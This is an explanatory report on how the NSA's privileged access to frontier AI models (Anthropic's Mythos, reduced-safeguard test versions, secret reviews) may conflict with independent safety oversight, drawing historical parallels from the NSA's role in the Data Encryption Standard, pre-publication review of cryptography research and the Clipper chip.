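# Security agencies' privileged access to frontier AI models and the integrity of safety oversight

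## What privileged access is and why it can conflict with oversight

Privileged access to artificial intelligence (AI) is access to a model, or to findings about it, that the public and outside researchers do not get. Governments seek it above all for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects the government's own, is central to this issue in the United States. In 2026 it began using frontier models and deciding which ones need government review. The Axios journalist Jim VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies' progress towards breaking encryption also alarmed the agency, and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause that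 work.

Oversight of AI depends on someone outside the company checking whether a model is safe enough to use, and on the public having reason to believe the findings. An agency with privileged access may be able to check this better than almost anyone, but it may also have its own reasons to prefer a particular finding or to keep its findings secret.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Safeguards are the refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with, for example, a break-in. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its faults before an enemy does. When the government classifies information, it marks it as secret and bars officials from sharing it outside an approved group. A security clearance is permission to join that group, granted after a government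 background check.

### Forms of access

Officials tend to use the word "access" without saying which kind they mean. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, did so when he said the agency wanted access to "all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the word could mean a service that the company controls, a version inside a government environment, or access for security tests of classified networks. Testers may also get a model without its safeguards, and an agency may get early news of what a company has found. These arrangements differ considerably in what an agency can do and learn.

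An agency gets the least access when it uses a model through the company's service. The model runs on computers that the company controls, and the agency's staff send it requests as any business customer would. They learn little beyond how well it handles their work. The company keeps the weights, can change the model or its safeguards and, unless the contract forbids it, can see what the staff ask. The agency can also lose this access. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, in June 2026. The cause was an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Defense One later reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions.

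When an agency runs a copy of a model inside a government network, its staff can give it classified material, and the company need not see what they ask. If the contract lets them alter the weights, they can also retrain the model. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company could "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which their staff depend. This protects soldiers and analysts if a vendor changes its mind. It also means that a company that forbids certain uses may have little more than a contract and the agency's word that they are not happening.

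Testers learn more from a reduced-safeguard model, a version from which the developer has removed some or all of the refusals and filters. When an ordinary model refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. Without the refusals, the tester can see what a criminal could do with the model after bypassing its safeguards or stealing its weights. In the United States, these versions go mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI-testing unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. According to NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply such versions, evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements allow for tests in classified settings.

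The version of a model that gives the best measure of its danger is also the most useful to an attacker. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a review window before release gives agencies time to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. It also warns that sensitive details about models accumulated in federal systems may attract thieves.

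An agency can get early access to a company's findings without using the model itself. The company tells it what its researchers or models have discovered before the public hears of it. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, and that this stayed secret for months. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is the deepest form of access because the agency learns about a possible weakness in systems that other people rely on, not just about the company's product. It can then prepare its own networks, warn the public or ask the company to stop. In principle it could also try to exploit the weakness, and for a while hardly anyone else would know that it had these options.

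*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes government access to models from access for independent evaluators, who provide assurance, and for defenders, who use models to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. Evaluators still have no agreed standard for "adequate" access, so a state agency may see a model earlier and in a more revealing form than the evaluators whose job is to vouch for it publicly.

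### The dual mission and the five roles

The NSA has a dual mission of breaking others' communications and protecting its own country's. The NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity as parts of cryptology, the science of codes. It also describes the agency as enabling "computer network operations", a term that covers breaking into networks as well as defending them. Even the agency's defensive cybersecurity arm has a role in offence, since the NSA lists "combined defense/offence operations with key government partners" among its functions.

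Both jobs require knowledge of how systems fail. A code-breaker who finds a weakness in a cipher has learned how to read an adversary's messages. If the code-breaker's own side uses the same cipher, the discovery also shows that its own messages are vulnerable.

An agency with these jobs can have five roles at once in relation to a single AI model. The first is as a user. Defense One, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, described the NSA's experimental use of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company initially withheld from public release because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

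As a buyer, the agency chooses among suppliers and sets terms, and it is large enough to reward or punish them. In the White House memorandum, Trump instructed agencies to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay" and to buy from several vendors. With limited exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with any company that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies.

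A tester measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Under the same memorandum, the NSA's director is jointly responsible for drafting standard methods for testing AI in national security. The government will publish these methods only "where appropriate".

A regulator decides whether, when and to whom a company may release its product. The law does not give the NSA this role, but reports suggest it may play it in practice. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the NSA's director decide which models meet a secret threshold of hacking ability, but it keeps the review voluntary and rules out any mandatory licence. VandeHei nonetheless likened the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several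 models.

In the remaining role, that of exploiter, an agency uses the flaws a model finds to get into other people's systems. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) describes the American government as one of the earliest and most prolific users of offensive cyber capabilities, which it built in part on zero-days. It adds that the NSA's own hackers found some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the maker.

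### One finding, five interests

Suppose a tester discovers, some weeks before a new model's release, that it can break into a widely used brand of office router. The tester now knows both that the router has a flaw and that the model can find and use it.

| An agency acting only as | would want the router's flaw | and would want the news about the model |
|---|---|---|
| user | repaired on its own network first | to cause no delay or new refusals that spoil the model for its work |
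| buyer | to cause no quarrel with a supplier | as a guide to which vendor's model is strongest |
| tester | in the hands of the router's maker | in a full record that others can check by repeating the test |
| regulator | closed before the model goes on sale | as grounds for a decision, under a rule that binds every company alike |
| exploiter | secret for as long as it works | kept quiet, so that nobody goes looking for the same hole |

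An agency that only tests models can report the flaw to the router's maker and the model's developer, then publish its findings once a fix is released. An agency that also exploits flaws has a reason to keep this one secret, which makes it hard to be open about the model. If its public test report described the break-in, the router's maker would look for the flaw, but a report that omitted the break-in would understate what the model can do without readers being able to tell.

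The American government decides whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh whether to tell the maker or keep quiet. The U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, explained the reasoning in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. He called immediate disclosure of every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" because rivals would keep hoarding theirs, but he thought withholding them all was equally irresponsible. The NSA's defensive and spying arms argued such cases out between themselves. If they could not agree, the agency's director made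 the final decision, FCW (2016) reported.

The conflict over flaws is old, and officials have openly acknowledged it. AI adds the conflict shown in the second column of the table. A process for deciding what to do about one router flaw does not obviously settle what the public should be told about a model that can find many such flaws.

Other pairings cause milder problems. Companies show less to a tester that can also penalise them. RUSI noted that AI developers are reluctant to open their models to the European Union's AI Office because it is a regulator. Companies also find it harder to refuse a "voluntary" review when the requesting agency belongs to a government that is a large customer. RUSI gave the example of a company that has little leverage to refuse after the government designates it a supply-chain risk.

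An agency could hold all five roles and still report every finding honestly, but people who see neither the findings nor the decisions cannot tell whether it did.

### The case for access

Evaluators need secret knowledge to judge some threats properly. If a model proposes a new attack on a cipher, the danger depends on how much the attack adds to what code-breakers at home and abroad can already do, which states keep secret. Only people with clearance can test whether a model could break into a classified military network. An evaluator who uses only public information will get some of these questions wrong, either overestimating or underestimating the danger.

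Skill is also scarce. VandeHei called the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red-team top models and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. That is easy to believe about encryption, given the agency's concentration of code-breaking talent, but it goes too far about testing in general. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased leading models.

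The government also depends on these products. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". It therefore has good reason to examine closely what it is buying. The companies stand to gain too. Under the White House memorandum, the NSA is to help willing developers protect their models from theft by sharing threat intelligence, running joint red-team exercises and helping to vet staff.

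RUSI objected to the terms of the American arrangement, but described government access itself as neither new nor necessarily illegitimate. The EU's AI Office may also demand to examine a model, but its powers are set out in a published statute, whereas the American threshold is classified and no outsider can see the criteria.

### What is at stake

Independent evaluation is testing by a body that neither gains from the result nor needs the tested party's consent to report it. One can check the first condition by finding out whether the tester, or the organisation above it, buys the model, uses it or profits from the flaws it finds, and the second by reading the agreement to see who can block publication. A private firm that a developer pays to test its model does not meet this standard. A government tester may not meet it either, because access under Executive Order 14409 comes with nondisclosure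 requirements, and the Congressional Research Service observed that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

Trust in AI companies is the expectation among customers, other governments and the public that a company does what it says about who gets its models, with which safeguards, and what it passes to a state. One test is to compare a company's public statements with contracts, court filings and later disclosures. Another is to watch what customers do. RUSI expects countries outside the United States to rely more on domestic models, or on open-weight models that anyone can download, if the US government keeps early access for itself. Purchasing and download figures could support or undermine that forecast.

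A safety claim is a developer's or government's public statement that a model's risk is acceptable, together with the evidence offered for it. The claim is credible to the extent that someone who does not trust the speaker could find out if it were false. An observer can therefore look at whether the evidence is public, whether a second qualified body can repeat the test, and whether an outside check has ever forced a correction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". A claim that rests on classified tests may well be true, and may have better evidence behind it than any public claim, but it has little credibility by this measure because only people the government has cleared to see the results can check it.

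## 1973–1998: the NSA's part in the Data Encryption Standard

In the 1970s the NSA secretly examined a commercial cipher, influenced its design and then vouched for it. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and American government offices used for more than twenty years. Outside experts soon suspected that the agency had weakened it, and they were partly right. The designers, a Senate committee and the NSA's historian have since described what happened, so outsiders can compare what the agency did with what the public heard at the time.

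The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, wanted a single cipher for all the government's unclassified computer data. It called for proposals in May 1973, received nothing suitable and tried again in August 1974. Hardly anyone outside the NSA had serious expertise in cryptography, so the Bureau asked the agency to judge the entries. Dickie George, who served on one of the evaluation teams, said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the agency had decided early on not to submit a cipher of its own because "we felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust" in one.

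IBM already had a candidate, a cipher called Lucifer that its employee Horst Feistel had supplied after Lloyds Bank asked the company in 1971 how to secure the messages of a cash dispenser. According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, Thomas Johnson's internal history for the NSA, an NSA research official learned that Walter Tuchman's team at IBM was adapting Lucifer for general use. The agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work jointly on the new version, so it was helping to design the cipher that the Bureau had asked it to judge.

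### Keys and S-boxes

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret string of ones and zeros, or bits. The method can be public as long as the key stays secret. Someone without the key can still try every possible key until readable text appears, which is called a brute-force attack. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work. A 10-bit key has 1,024 possible values, and the 56-bit key of DES has 2^56, or about 72 million billion.

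DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, enough for eight typed characters. It splits each 64-bit block into two halves and puts them through sixteen rounds. In each round it mixes one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight substitution tables, or S-boxes, shuffles the output and combines it with the other half. Each S-box is a fixed table that replaces six bits with four.

The S-boxes are the only part of DES that isn't linear. In every other part, each output bit is a sum of certain input bits, so without the S-boxes an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of linear equations and solve them for the key. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that even S-boxes that were close to linear would have left the cipher open to attack.

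The Bureau published the full tables in 1975, but not the reasons for choosing the numbers in them. Critics feared that the tables hid a backdoor, a pattern that would let the NSA recover messages without trying all the keys. At a September 1976 workshop on the cipher's mathematics, participants complained that IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss this publicly.

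### The dispute over 56 bits

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford University, objected that the key was too short. In a 1977 paper they proposed a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, for a total of 10^12 keys a second. Trying all 2^56 possible keys would take about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours, and finding the right one would take half that time on average. The table gives the same calculation for the other key lengths that came up during the cipher's development.

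| Key length | Where it came up | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | what the NSA wanted | 2.8 × 10^14 | 4.7 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES as adopted | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | IBM's position before the bargaining | 1.8 × 10^19 | 7 months |
| 128 bits | an earlier version of Lucifer | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^19 years |

Diffie and Hellman estimated that the machine would cost $20 million. Richard Clayton, of the University of Cambridge, estimated that this came to about $50,000 a key when spread over one year. Few criminals could have afforded the machine, but a large intelligence agency could.

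The Bureau had already heard this argument at its two workshops in 1976. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), Bureau officials said that a brute-force attack with their existing machinery would take 17,000 years, which implies equipment that tries about 130,000 keys a second. One of Diffie and Hellman's chips, working alone, would have needed some 2,300 years, so most of the gap between 17,000 years and their 20 hours comes from the number of chips. The main disagreement was over whether anyone could build a million such chips and keep them all running.

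Cost estimates varied widely. The National Bureau of Standards' report on the September workshop gave a cost of at least $72 million for a machine that would be ready in 1990 and would probably not work. One participant said $200 million and thought nobody would ever build it. Others expected the cost to fall tenfold every five years. The general response was that the key would still be good enough for money transfers and other economic data. Yet the Bureau had heard at its August workshop that the number of logic gates on a chip would grow from about 3,000 in 1975 to about 250,000 in 1981, which gave the critics' forecast some support.

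A slightly longer key would have made most of this argument unnecessary. Eight more bits would have multiplied the work of trying every key by 256, so Diffie and Hellman's $20 million machine would have cost about $5 billion. If costs fell tenfold every five years, those eight bits would have added about twelve years of safety.

The NSA answered that DES was strong enough for its purpose. It certified that it knew of no mathematical weakness in the cipher and recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. An NSA instructor was a little franker with the agency's own staff in a secret 1981 lecture. The instructor said that the agency still knew no way to break DES except by trying all 2^56 keys, but added that the designers had not had an opponent as powerful as the Soviet Union in mind and that DES did not meet the agency's own "high grade standards".

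In the lecture, the instructor also addressed the question cynics kept asking, whether the NSA was breaking DES, and said it was not. On whether it could, the instructor replied, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." Answering no would give foreign governments an upper limit on the agency's code-breaking power, and answering yes would give them a lower limit. An agency that breaks codes therefore has a reason not to answer even when the honest answer would reassure people, so critics could not infer either answer from the NSA's silence.

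### What the Senate found and what the NSA's historian wrote

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began investigating in late 1977. Its staff interviewed people from the NSA, the Bureau, IBM and other organisations, and studied more than 200 pages of documents. The full study was classified, but in April 1978 the committee published a four-page summary.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way". It found that IBM had invented the cipher and made all the important decisions. It also found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. Most of the scientists consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

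That forecast held up, as nobody publicly broke a DES message until 1997. But the government renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993, extending it long past the period the scientists had vouched for. George said the NSA's evaluators had not expected DES to last so long either, so they had made no provision for lengthening the key.

Johnson's history gives a less reassuring account of the bargaining. The history was secret until the NSA declassified large parts of it in response to a request. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes government documents, describes the request in *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008).

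According to the NSA's history, officials disagreed about whether to help the Bureau. Those in favour argued that protecting America's own communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's. Once they won, the debate turned to "minimizing the damage". A single influential standard might drive out competing ciphers, leaving the agency fewer to worry about. The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher, including its S-boxes, against every attack except brute force. It also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Censors blacked out the sentence about 48 bits in one released copy of the history but left it legible in another.

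The compromise key length of 56 bits was halfway between the 48 bits the NSA had wanted and 64 bits. A brute-force search took 256 times as much work as it would have with a 48-bit key, and a 64-bit key would have multiplied that work by another 256.

None of this makes the Senate summary false, since persuading a company to accept a shorter key is not the same as tampering with its design. But the summary did not mention that the agency had asked for a 48-bit key, or that officials had discussed how to limit the harm that a good public cipher would do to their code-breaking. Jay Stowsky, a scholar quoted by Gizmodo, later described the arrangement as a deal in which IBM got the NSA's help and the agency got control of the key length and the right to review research before publication. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's finding that IBM made all the decisions. Johnson's word "compromised"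 suggests something between Stowsky's account and the committee's.

### Why the S-boxes turned out to be strong

The S-boxes remained a mystery until around 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way of attacking ciphers. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) is a book-length account of the method.

Differential cryptanalysis works with pairs of messages. Following one message through sixteen rounds is hopeless because unknown key bits are mixed in at every S-box. The attacker instead chooses two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference between them. Both messages meet the same key bits, so these cancel out:

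(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are corresponding pieces of the two messages, k is the piece of key, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The attacker therefore knows the difference entering the S-box without knowing the key.

The difference between the outputs is less certain, but some values are more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example from the first S-box, there are 32 pairs of inputs whose difference is 110100. Only eight of the sixteen possible output differences occur, and one of them, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who predicts 0010 will be right a quarter of the time. By linking such predictions from round to round, the attacker can work out how the two encrypted messages should differ. When a pair shows that difference, the predictions were probably right, and the attacker can start to recover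 bits of the key.

Coppersmith disclosed that IBM had designed the S-boxes to make each of an attacker's predictions unlikely to succeed and to force the attacker to make many of them. Under one rule, no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so no single prediction could succeed more than a quarter of the time. Other rules spread a small difference across more S-boxes as the rounds went on, so that each round involved at least 1.6 on average. Over the twelve rounds that an attacker has to predict, this requires about 19 predictions. If they are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is at most (1/4)^19, or about one in 275 billion.

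The actual attack was harder still. Biham and Shamir estimated that it needed 2^47.2 chosen messages, about 160 trillion. That is far fewer than the 2^56 possible keys, but the attacker has to get the victim's own machine to encrypt every message, which would take about five years at a million messages a second. By contrast, attackers can try keys on their own equipment without the victim noticing.

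Coppersmith was defending his own work and admitted to "strong opinions" about it, but Biham and Shamir, who had no such stake, got results that supported his account. They found that changing the S-boxes, even just reordering them, made DES much easier to break. Anyone could also check the published tables against Coppersmith's rules. The tables that critics had taken for a likely backdoor were protecting users from an attack the critics did not yet know about. This did not prove that the S-boxes were the best possible. In the early 1990s the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui found another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed somewhat less data, and there is no evidence that the designers had prepared for it.

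It is still unclear who deserves the credit for the S-boxes' strength. Coppersmith wrote that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and mentioned only "technical advice" from the NSA. Tuchman insisted that the agency "did not dictate a single wire". But Alan Konheim, another designer, recalled sending the S-boxes to Washington and getting back different ones, and George told an audience in 2011, "We had to change the S-boxes." All these accounts are consistent with the NSA having wanted strong S-boxes.

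After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed the attack. Coppersmith wrote that publishing them would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. Meanwhile, other people's ciphers remained vulnerable to it. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed one, FEAL, apparently without knowing about the attack, and in 1990 a researcher used the method to break a version of it.

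### The machine of 1998

In 1997, volunteers using the idle time of thousands of computers broke a DES message in 96 days, in a contest run by the company RSA Security. American officials still said that cracking DES was far slower and more expensive than outside cryptographers believed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-rights group, spent about $250,000 building a machine to show that they were wrong. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, which ended the argument about the key.

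Diffie and Hellman had been right that such a machine was possible, but the workshop had been too optimistic in forecasting that costs would fall tenfold every five years. At that rate, their design would have cost little more than $1,000 by 1998. Even so, a small charity could now afford a machine that the experts of 1976 had expected to cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. In his foreword to the EFF's book about the machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES anyway, because the world had invested so much in equipment that relied on it.

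Advising in secret, the NSA had strengthened the S-boxes in DES and weakened the key, and outsiders needed about 15 years to tell which was which. Critics were right from the beginning that the key was too short, which they could check with arithmetic and a guess at chip prices. Their suspicion of the S-boxes was mistaken, but judging those required a code-breaking technique that the NSA and IBM were keeping secret. The NSA could have dispelled that suspicion at any time by publishing the design rules, but doing so would have revealed the technique.

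The long effort to find out what the NSA had done also changed the field. Route Fifty reported George's view that DES gave civilian researchers their first big problem to work on, and that the agency no longer had a monopoly on cryptography after it.

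## 1977–1998: research review, a civilian standards law and the Clipper chip

After DES, a growing number of people outside the NSA understood cryptography. Over the next two decades, the agency argued with them and with Congress about who could publish research, who should write the government's civilian security standards, and whether the public should rely on a cipher it could not inspect.

### Review before publication

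In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, scheduled a symposium that included several papers on new kinds of encryption. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the society then received a letter warning that the speakers and the IEEE itself might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. American law classed encryption equipment as a munition, and the export rules also covered technical information about it. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) explains that officials had applied such rules even to scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend.

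Joseph Meyer, who wrote the letter, gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The IEEE went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

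In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office issued a secrecy order forbidding Davida to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Patent Office gave no reason, end date or indication of how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler received a similar order. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. Inman later told Congress that a board of the NSA's most senior staff would have to approve any future request for such an order.

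In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. They thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed with their view of the existing rules.

Research funding gave the NSA another source of influence. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds much university research, agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but would not accept unexplained objections. In 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA cipher. He said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two researchers talk to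 the NSA about funding instead. The NSF funded Adleman anyway, but required him to report any results that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this condition and negotiated different wording, pointing out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

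The NSA could explain in general terms why it wanted restraint. Published research might lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers the NSA could not break, or alert them to weaknesses in the ones they already used. It might also help them attack American codes, which stayed in service for decades. Some equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing codes meant to last until 2030. But businesses increasingly needed good encryption to prevent fraud, and Wallerstein noted that too much secrecy could itself damage national security.

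Inman would not go into more detail. In a 1982 article, written after he moved to the Central Intelligence Agency, he rejected the complaint that the government had not made its case. He argued that the reasons for protecting information were "more often than not even more sensitive than the basic technical information itself". If so, researchers asked to hold back a paper could not expect to see the full case for doing so.

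The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. None of them sought a security clearance for the task, so they could not judge for themselves how much secrecy was necessary. They provisionally accepted that some restrictions were needed but rejected a compulsory system, partly because they could not assess the case for one and partly because they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

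Under the group's 1981 procedure, the NSA would consult the scientific societies and then name the areas of research that concerned it. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and, "to the extent feasible", explain any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers did not have to take part, and those who did could ignore the advice.

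Davida was the only member of the group to oppose the plan. In a minority report he argued against any restraints. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

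By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the procedure. It raised security concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how these were settled. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a large share of them must have been willing to cooperate. Judging by these figures, the agency seems to have used its influence sparingly, but it is unclear whether it was right about the two papers or whether researchers with more sensitive results avoided the review.

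The NSA was not entirely satisfied either, because authors submitted papers to the agency and the journal at the same time. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might be published before anyone could stop it. Wallerstein also cautioned against assuming that the scheme would work elsewhere, because cryptography was a tiny field with few troublesome papers and the agency reviewing them understood the subject.

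### The Computer Security Act and the 1989 memorandum

Researchers could ignore the NSA's advice, but federal agencies had to follow the government's security standards. In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive called NSDD-145. According to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, it made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of telecommunications and computer systems, with authority to approve all standards, techniques and equipment. In 1985 GAO warned Congress that the directive was so open-ended that it could draw the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, into protecting information unrelated to national security.

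The NSA had sought this role. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a web page by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, quotes an internal memorandum in which Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive. A later White House directive extended the NSA's authority to some computer systems outside the government.

Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards, soon to become NIST, responsible for standards protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. The Bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. In *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*, Agres (1988) reported that the law took control of such decisions away from the military.

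In March 1989 the NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman, and NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, signed a memorandum on cooperation between their agencies, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) reported. The memorandum created a working group with three members from each agency. Before NIST disclosed any planned work on technical security methods, the group would check that the work was consistent with national security. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there it could go to the president through the National Security Council. Work on the disputed matter would stop in the meantime.

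| | Computer Security Act of 1987 | Memorandum of 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's part | gives NIST technical advice where appropriate | reviews NIST's plans through a joint working group |
| When someone can object | once the commerce secretary has issued a standard | before NIST makes its plans public |
| Who settles a dispute | the president, who cannot delegate the decision | the two agencies, then the two secretaries, then possibly the president |
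| Who learns of a change | two congressional committees and the public | possibly nobody outside the government |

That May, Milton Socolar of GAO told a House subcommittee that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA "more than the consultative role" that Congress had intended. He also objected that NIST had agreed to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without evaluating them itself (Socolar 1989, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*). The memorandum listed research that the NSA would do, including on cryptography, but set out no equivalent work for NIST.

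NIST answered that the working group would only discuss proposals for new research and would have no say over finished standards. Socolar replied that the NSA could still hold up a project that NIST wanted. He acknowledged that the wording might matter less than how firmly NIST and the commerce secretary used their powers.

Five years later, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached much the same view. Its *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994) said that the memorandum appeared to cede "much more authority" to the NSA than the Act had granted. Staff from the two agencies could delay, change or abandon a proposed standard without the public notice that the Act required when a president overruled one.

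Officials at both agencies called these concerns "misperceptions". They told the Office of Technology Assessment that NIST had kept its full authority and that the NSA only advised. They noted that no president had ever used the Act's procedure for overruling a standard, and took this as a sign that the relationship worked well. This is weak evidence, because an agency that can stop a proposal at the planning stage does not need to ask a president to overturn the finished standard. Brooks gave a more persuasive defence of early review. He said that if the NSA waited for NIST to announce a cryptographic standard before objecting, the technology would already be public.

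The search for a digital signature standard is one example of how this could work in practice. A digital signature lets the recipient of an electronic document check who sent it and whether it has been altered. NIST asked for suitable methods in 1982 but did not approve a standard until May 1994. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the delay partly to national security concerns about the spread of strong encryption and, later, to patent problems. RSA was already the usual commercial choice, but it can encrypt messages as well as sign them, which government sources told the National Research Council was one reason for rejecting it. The government also wanted a cheaper, royalty-free method. The method NIST approved could sign documents but not encrypt them, so federal agencies still lacked a standard way to exchange secret keys.

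### Key escrow and the Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, and that the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES version.

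The White House announced the alternative, the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993, calling it "a voluntary program", as quoted by USACM (1994), a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery. The government had ways to encourage its use, though. Manufacturers needed a licence to export strong encryption and could expect to be refused, but they would be able to export Clipper products freely. Administration officials told the National Research Council that they also hoped federal purchases would lower the price and attract private buyers. The OTA report concluded that this was part of a long-term strategy to slow the spread of encryption that the government could not break.

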